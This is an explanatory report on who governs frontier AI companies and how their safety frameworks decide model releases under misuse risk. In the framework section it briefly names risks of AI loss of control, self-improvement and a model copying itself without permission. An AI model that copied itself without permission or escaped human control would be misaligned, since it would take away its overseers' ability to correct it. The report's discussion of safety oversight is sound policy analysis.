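# Who controls frontier AI companies, and how they weigh the risk of misuse by hostile states and groups

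## Who controls the companies that build frontier AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, a division of Alphabet; Meta; and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading developers in China. A fairly small number of executives, directors and large shareholders at these companies decide how capable to make the next model, when to release it and who may use it.

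Their choices also affect people who have never dealt with them, partly through misuse, which is the deliberate use of a model by a person, group or state to harm others. A government's hackers might, for example, use a model to break into another country's networks. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access can watch for abuse and close accounts. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model). Once a developer has published a model this way, it cannot in practice take it back.

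People disagree about who should make decisions on frontier AI. Some would leave them to the developers, and some would give governments a veto. Others want capable models spread widely so that nobody holds special power over them. Still others think the public must consent before such systems are built. Today, company law and each company's own governing documents mostly determine who decides.

### Shareholders, directors and chief executives

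Anthropic described how an American corporation works by default in the 2023 post that introduced its own unusual structure. Shareholders elect the directors, and only shareholders can remove or sue them. The directors choose the chief executive and supervise the company's leaders, who hire and manage the staff. Shareholders do not ordinarily vote on products, so the chief executive decides whether to release a model unless the board takes up the question. If the board objects strongly enough, it can replace the chief executive, and shareholders can in turn replace the directors.

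A shareholder has voting control when they hold enough votes to decide elections and proposals, regardless of how much of the company's value they own. Where every share has one vote, founders lose control as they sell stock to raise money. Many technology companies avoid this by issuing several classes of shares with different voting rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

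OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A board with such a purpose can hold back a profitable model without failing in its duty to investors. But as Anthropic pointed out in 2023, the legal form does not make directors answerable to anyone other than shareholders, so the public could do little about a board that cared only for revenue. Anthropic therefore created a trust with no shareholders of its own and gave it power over the board. The non-profit from which OpenAI's business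 grew holds similar power over OpenAI's board.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and later built a commercial business under the non-profit's control. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the corporation, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Foundation controls the corporation through a separate right to appoint and remove all of its directors. Its stake alone would not ordinarily give it control, and the investors who own the rest do not elect any directors.

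The attorneys general of California and Delaware shaped these terms. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, so it needed both officials not to oppose the restructuring. California set its conditions in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed in October 2025. The memorandum confirms the Foundation's power over directors and gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures, up to halting the release of a model.

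The committee may use that power even against a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Like other frontier developers, OpenAI has a safety framework, which is a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do if it finds them. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the committee can overrule an approval. Delaware's attorney general also required the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security, which goes beyond the usual balancing duty.

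Few companies in any industry have given an outside body such a specific veto. Its weak point is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, which is therefore supervised largely by its own members. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is much better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. But she doubts that directors who sit on both boards can ignore the prospect of profit, and she notes that OpenAI does not have to publish much that would help outsiders judge whether they do.

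OpenAI has reduced the overlap between its two boards where it matters most. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was earlier one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. However, the two men are not a majority of the Foundation's board, which chooses its own successors, and the Foundation has no shareholders or members who could vote its directors out.

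OpenAI may go public. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for an initial public offering to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It set no date and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Mint also reported talks with the Trump administration about a government stake. Neither side has disclosed the terms. OpenAI's October 2025 structure was still in place in November 2026.

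### Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to go public. It published its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Using the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) estimates in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the listing and an accompanying private sale left the company with about $117 billion after fees.

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, two of which consist of a single share each. These two shares determine who governs the company but give their holders no claim on profits.

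Seven co-founders of Anthropic control its Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. They are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. Holders of Class A shares, the only kind on sale to the public, split the other 49.9 per cent, however many of those shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven has one vote in the LLC, and the majority decides. Wise (2026) concludes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can therefore direct the controlling share. Benjamin Mann, whom people often describe as a co-founder, has no part in the LLC.

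The founders also own Class A shares, which add to their share of a general vote. The figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* give each founder 3.2 per cent of the Class A stock after the listing, which carries 1.6 per cent of the total vote. Together, the seven founders' Class A shares carry about 11 per cent, bringing their total to around 61 per cent of general votes if they vote together. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would reduce the 11 per cent but not the 50.1 per cent.

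Anthropic's shareholders elect three of its seven directors in general votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. The Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove those directors but gives it almost no say in other shareholder votes. Anthropic created the share in 2023 and phased in the Trust's power over several years. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to Zinner, one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the Trust can fill only three on its own.

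The Trust has five seats, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees receive pay but no shares. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a board committee at Anthropic that includes Daniela Amodei. Stock-exchange rules normally reserve such committees for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

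Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, described the choice of trustees to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's board picked the original five, and the founders took part in the choice. Earlier trustees chose the present ones, who are therefore less directly tied to the founders, but nobody outside the company and the Trust has ever had a vote in choosing trustees.

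The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from the prospectus that they would have to act through the directors they elect, and replace those directors if they refused. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus also rules out any role for the Trust in daily management or setting strategy. This is close to Anthropic's plan in 2023, when it expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and focus on extreme events, for instance by ensuring that the leadership had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risk instead of rushing to be first to market.

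Other shareholders can in some circumstances take away the Trust's powers. The 2023 design included what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power, on the reasoning that the company would by then have more experience and the stakes would be higher. Under the 2026 structure, employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few special matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that the number an employee gets depends almost entirely on how much stock the employee has pledged to charity, and reads the prospectus to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. On that reading, the Trust is a strong check on outside investors, who cannot assemble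 the votes to remove it, but a considerably weaker one on a leadership that has the staff's support.

#### When the founders leave

The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then it keeps its full weight, so if only three founders remain, two of them could direct 50.1 per cent of the vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same way as those of the Class A holders. This rule will matter mainly after a founder leaves or when one abstains, because seven founders who all vote yes or no cannot tie.

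If the founders' Class F share lapsed, the Class E shares would lapse with it, and Class A holders would decide general votes by themselves. They would not gain control of the board, because the Trust's Class T share has no expiry date. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors would face election in any year. American companies once adopted staggered boards of this kind to slow hostile takeovers, but most large ones have since dropped them. Even if the Class T share passed to an owner with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

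The Trust would then be the most powerful body in the company, and thezvi doubts that it has the right members, calling it a good governance body that does not look like an AI safety body. The current membership gives some support to that view, since it covers global health, national security, central banking and physics. Christiano, the researcher on the original list whose main work was AI safety, has since gone to OpenAI's Foundation.

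#### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for the company to defer to the board on this. In 2023 Anthropic wrote, in a nonbinding statement of intent, that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI". The trustees receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release but do not vote on the release.

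Without a special rule, Dario Amodei and his managers decide at Anthropic, and the directors can step in if they choose, as at most companies. A board with a Trust-appointed majority may well step in more readily than most. OpenAI's arrangement is more definite on this point because a named committee has written authority to stop a specific kind of act.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The remaining large American developers have no trust or foundation above the board. Each is a larger business in which AI is one part and founders hold the deciding votes.

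Alphabet has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes or no votes each. Its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the ten-vote shares and together hold just over half of all votes, although neither has run the company since 2019. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. The board could dismiss Pichai, and the two co-founders could replace the board if they agreed.

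Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta while owning less than 15 per cent of its shares. He is also its chairman and chief executive, and in 2025 he brought in Alexandr Wang to lead the company's AI work. Directors who tried to remove Zuckerberg could lose their seats at the next shareholder vote. His control also limits what other shareholders can do about risks to the public. In a case outside AI, activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

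SpaceX took over xAI before going public in June 2026. Elon Musk, its chief executive, controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes, so he has the final say over xAI's models. The Straits Times contrasts this with Anthropic's plan, which spreads control over seven people. Under that plan, Dario Amodei needs the support of at least three of the others to carry a vote of the Class F share. However, the seven have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group in 2020, so they may not check one another as strangers might.

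### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese state

DeepSeek is a private company and publishes no prospectus or annual report. Liang Wenfeng, its chief executive, founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had built. According to Chinese company records that journalists examined in early 2025, he controlled about 84 per cent of the company. That would give him the final say over every release. DeepSeek has released its best-known models with open weights.

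Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, has shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of its senior managers, can nominate a simple majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the Partnership can install someone else until the next annual meeting. The board appoints the chief executive, a post that Eddie Wu took up in 2023. As at Anthropic, a group that picks its own members chooses most of the board, though Alibaba's partners have a financial stake in the company and Anthropic's trustees do not.

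Ownership explains less about a Chinese developer than about an American one, because the state has formal and informal ways to direct a company in which it holds no shares. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require developers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before offering the service to the public in China, which allows regulators to delay a launch. The rules do not cover research or services that a company keeps from the Chinese public, so they are poorly suited to controlling what foreigners do with downloaded weights. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support and assist state intelligence work, and company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party branches. State funds have also bought golden shares, very small stakes with special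 rights. In 2021 one such fund acquired 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of its three board seats.

Informal pressure is harder to trace and may matter more. Alibaba came under such pressure in November 2020, when the authorities halted the listing of its affiliate Ant Group shortly after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. In 2021 they fined Alibaba the equivalent of $2.8 billion for abusing its market position, and Ma largely withdrew from public life for a time. Officials have been friendlier to DeepSeek. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and another with President Xi Jinping the following month. In March 2025 reporters wrote that some of the company's staff faced limits on foreign travel. These events suggest that Liang could hardly refuse a request from officials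 about which models to build, though they don't prove that officials make those decisions.

### Investors, suppliers and state funds

Training frontier models takes far more computing capacity than the younger developers can pay for out of their sales. They get the money and the machines from a few large companies, several of which are also their competitors. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI's commercial company after the 2025 restructuring, slightly more than the Foundation. Nvidia, the chip designer, and Amazon were among the investors in a later round of $122 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. These investors cannot elect any of the company's directors, because the Foundation appoints the whole board.

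Anthropic's largest outside holders are Amazon, with 14.6 per cent of the stock, and Google, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's, with 13.4 per cent. Both hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in the private sale that accompanied the listing. Zinner counts five of these seven companies as existing suppliers of chips or computing capacity to Anthropic. A Class N share becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, but the buyer only joins the holders who split the 49.9 per cent.

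Suppliers have a different kind of right through their contracts, which govern when Anthropic may draw on promised financing, which deliveries release a payment and what happens if Anthropic falls behind on rent. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as its chips reached specified milestones, and paid $2.5 billion of that at the listing. Google's purchase of about $10 billion reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from it to $10 billion, half the previous amount. Broadcom provides equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money for some of the payments for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

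Anthropic's contractual commitments put pressure on it even if its creditors make no threats. They total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic must pay much of the total whether or not it uses the capacity, including contracts that thezvi lists as worth $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. The company's revenue over the twelve months to September was $35 billion, about half of what it owes in the next twelve. It is in no immediate danger, because it had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and also has the proceeds of the listing. But the commitments run for many years, and only sales of successful models can cover them. A board that wanted to hold back a model for a year would have to consider how to pay those bills,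 even if its creditors had few votes.

Investors without votes can still influence a company in a crisis. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the company's staff helped bring him back within days, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts.

Funds owned by Gulf monarchies have invested in the same companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. These holdings have attracted particular concern because the governments behind them are autocratic. The funds have little formal power as shareholders, because the Foundation fills every seat on OpenAI's board, the Trust and the founders together can fill every seat on Anthropic's, and Musk controls SpaceX. Any influence the funds have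 would come from the prospect of further investment. In a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that the implied promise of future investment could give such backers some soft power over the company.

The table sets out the legal position in each company and, where one owner's votes reduce it to a formality, the practical one.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release |
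|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | The board of the commercial company | The chief executive; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, by written authority |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors, one of them subject to a further approval; general shareholder votes, in which the founders have a majority, elect three | The board; the Trust only by way of the directors it elects | The chief executive by default; the board if it steps in, though the prospectus does not make its role clear |
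| Alphabet | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes | The board | The chief executive, or the board |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes | In practice only Zuckerberg, who holds the post | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders; Elon Musk has control through shares with extra votes | In practice only Musk, who holds the post | Musk |
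| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, as controlling owner | In practice only Liang, who holds the post | Liang; Chinese regulators, for services offered to the public in China |
| Alibaba | Shareholders; the Alibaba Partnership nominates a majority of directors | The board | The chief executive or the board; Chinese regulators, for services offered to the public in China |

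## The view that developers should decide, and how they do it

In most of the companies just compared, only the company's executives and directors can stop a release. Many people who run frontier developers think the decision should stay with them, though they disagree about how far companies should coordinate. Mark Zuckerberg wants each company to be responsible for its own products, with no industry body or government agency above it, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have asked for common standards and sometimes for government backing, but under the arrangements they have agreed so far, each developer still decides about its own models.

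### The case for developers

Supporters of this view argue that developers know their systems best because they have the unreleased model, the staff who trained it and the records of how customers used earlier versions. OpenAI adds that nobody can foresee every danger from theory. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles", which means releasing gradually more capable models and using the problems with each one to improve the next.

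Government testers have fewer resources. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models, but ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders are concerned it lacks the expertise and money to examine the most complex ones. Those insiders have an interest in that conclusion, and a larger budget would solve part of the problem.

Models also change faster than governments can write rules. In 2026 White House officials considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, publicly opposed it, according to 李's Chinese-language account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. So government is slow partly because industry leaders have delayed it.

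Another argument is that if a careful company stops, less careful ones will keep going, and the careful company will lose its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic used this reasoning when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is persuasive for a single company, but every company near the frontier can use it, and if they all do, none of them stops. This is why several of the argument's supporters also want rules that bind their rivals.

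Sam Altman has added an argument about freedom. In an interview Politico published on 4 October 2026, he said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for "people having the agency". According to Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things*, he called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" for one laboratory to keep a dangerous technology to itself and hand out the benefits. He would reject that arrangement even if it guaranteed no major hacks, scams or other misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than harm.

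Altman would not, however, accept "really catastrophic risk", and gave a serious loss of control to AI as an example, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* similarly rejects a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions of people, and equally one in which a single company or a few companies control the economy. Altman had made the same point about concentrated power in an April essay on OpenAI's principles.

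That leaves a wide range of harms between a scam and a catastrophe. The pollster Adam Carlson, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'*, objected that Altman talked about accepting bad things without specifying what he meant. It is unclear, for example, whether Altman would accept an attack that shut down a hospital network for a week. His argument also supports wide public access to AI more directly than it supports letting OpenAI choose which harms to risk, as the company does now.

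### From a threat to a signature

Developers make most of these choices through their safety frameworks. The details differ, but a release decision usually goes through the same steps.

OpenAI begins by naming the threats it will test for. It tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Severe means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas met this standard in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes further research categories, such as a model copying itself without permission, for which OpenAI did not yet have good tests.

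This choice matters because a company may not test for a danger it has left off the list. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its pre-release assessments, which had checked whether a new model could help someone swing an election or run an effective propaganda campaign. OpenAI now relies on its terms of service and on watching for abuse after release. The risk that a government will use a model to manipulate voters abroad therefore no longer affects whether OpenAI releases it.

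The company then sets a capability threshold for each threat, a level of dangerous ability at which it must add stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open "unprecedented new pathways" to it. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes an important obstacle to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

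Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for example, depend on who receives help and how much damage they could do. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a more capable group, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to make a new weapon whose damage could go far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

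A model that falls below CB-2 could still save a skilled team months of work on a known pathogen, so falling below CB-2 does not mean that Anthropic considers the model harmless in expert hands. Whether a model reaches CB-2 also depends on how evaluators interpret words such as "significantly" and "far beyond", which no test score can settle. Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a new pathogen, so they infer the answer from safer tasks that resemble parts of the work.

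Evaluators then test the model by questioning it, giving it practice networks to attack and asking specialists to probe its abilities. Some run trials to measure uplift, which is how much using the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Evaluators try to switch off the model's usual refusals for these tests, because a determined user might find a way around them. Success shows that the model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better prompt or better software tools might have changed the result. Careful developers therefore also ask whether the evidence is good enough to rule out a dangerous ability.

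If a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards to reduce the harm the model can do, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, monitoring accounts, checking who customers are and protecting the trained parameters from theft. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A Critical model could do damage without being released, for example if someone stole it.

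Finally, the company judges the risk that remains after it has applied the safeguards, and someone approves or blocks the release. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It sets no maximum probability of disaster against which an outsider could check the company's judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it is vague about how certain the company must be. A fixed limit would be hard to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic with any precision. But without one, two sensible executives could make opposite decisions from the same test results without breaking the rules.

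### What happens when a rival goes first

A company that follows these steps may find that a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker protections. Several developers account for this by considering some version of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. If criminals can use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model may inconvenience honest customers and prevent little crime.

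OpenAI wrote such a clause into its framework in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. To make an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the danger in the world has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

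Anthropic at first went further in the opposite direction. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. By 2024 Anthropic had added a note that it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and that it would then also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general promise to pause. The company would no longer stop on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

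The rewritten policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that the two lists can differ but would expect Anthropic to try very hard to meet the standard it recommends for everyone, and doubts that the policy will make it do so. In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports and a list of safety goals. According to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of those reports and must approve the reviewers. The trustees can therefore obtain independent evidence, but they still have no vote on a release.

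Google DeepMind and Meta take competitors into account in different ways. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 edition of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, treats a risk as Critical if Meta's model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a specified catastrophe, so a model that only matched what existing tools allowed would not meet the threshold.

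xAI's framework of August 2025 has no clause like OpenAI's. It sets numerical targets, such as answering fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. A target of this kind is easier to check than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize", but it measures how well the refusals work and not how dangerous the model would be without them.

| Developer and edition | Thresholds | Who signs | When a rival releases a comparable model |
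|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | The chief executive or someone he designates, on the advice of an internal group; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can overrule an approval | May relax safeguards if the rival's are weaker, on stated conditions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A separate threshold for each kind of threat, such as CB-1 and CB-2 | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under the editions before the 2026 rewrite | No promise to pause unless Anthropic has a significant lead |
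| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and loss of control | Internal governance bodies | Treats the value of strict measures as dependent on wide adoption |
| Meta, February 2025 | High and Critical, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons | Senior company leaders | Counts what other tools allow when it decides whether a model is Critical |
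| xAI, August 2025 | Numerical targets for how the model behaves in tests | Staff whom xAI makes responsible for particular risks | No clause like OpenAI's |

Clauses about rivals are easier to justify for a single release than when several companies use them. If one developer relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, a third company may then relax its own because two competitors have done so. Each change adds only a little risk, but the general level of protection falls. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment would at least let outsiders see this happening. The change is harder to notice when the comparison with rivals is part of the risk threshold, as at Meta, because the model never officially counts as dangerous.

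### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI faced its own highest threshold, Critical, for the first time. Early that month, internal tests of a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, showed large advances in cybersecurity and in writing software with little supervision. OpenAI considered these results alongside the views of experts and concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

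"Cannot rule out" meant that the evidence no longer supported a confident judgement that Astra was below the Critical threshold. Since Critical models need safeguards during development, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. But it had not finished deciding what Critical safeguards should be, so it had to work out the rest while it held a model that might already need them. The 2025 critique of its framework had pointed out this gap, and the April 2025 edition required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable standards.

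On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. The next day Altman told an interviewer that nobody intellectually honest could fail to "feel the weight of responsibility", and that OpenAI had much more capable models coming soon, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). OpenAI announced the release on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, was the public face of the launch. A limited group of organisations received Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give the full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

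Supporters of developers' authority can point out that OpenAI tested the model, changed its classification and warned the public within days, which few regulators could have done. The company also chose the more cautious reading of uncertain results, although this was bound to attract unwelcome attention before a launch.

Yet OpenAI released the model only 27 days after the first warning, and it made every judgement that decided the outcome. It had written the definition of Critical, run the tests, chosen the new safeguards and decided that they were good enough. The Foundation's safety committee could have stopped the release but did not. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can release a model rated Critical once it has satisfied itself that stronger safeguards have dealt with the danger.

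### Rules that companies make together

A framework binds only the company that wrote it, which can also change it. In the autumn of 2026 the American developers began supplementing their frameworks with joint commitments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September, committed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to the same basic controls. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's central principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

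Each signatory promised four layers of control. The company will monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will independently assess the monitoring. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and ensure the company fixes any problems.

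Outside auditing is the largest change, because frontier developers have until now done much of their own safety testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. One company could give a demanding evaluator full access to its models while another hired a lenient one, and both could claim to have kept their promise.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and left open the possibility that governments would later turn these measures into law. For now the accord adds no legal requirements, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."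 Several important companies did not sign. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign either, so the accord does little to address the worry that careful American companies will lose ground to Chinese ones.

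#### A standards body

The regular meetings could lead to a more permanent standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis had proposed such a body in July, with American government support. The companies then sought federal involvement, and when that effort stalled, the White House told them to reach agreement within the industry first.

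SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting accidents and security failures, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out what companies must do to keep the safety promises they have already made. These tasks would address several gaps in the accord. For example, accrediting auditors to a single standard would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor.

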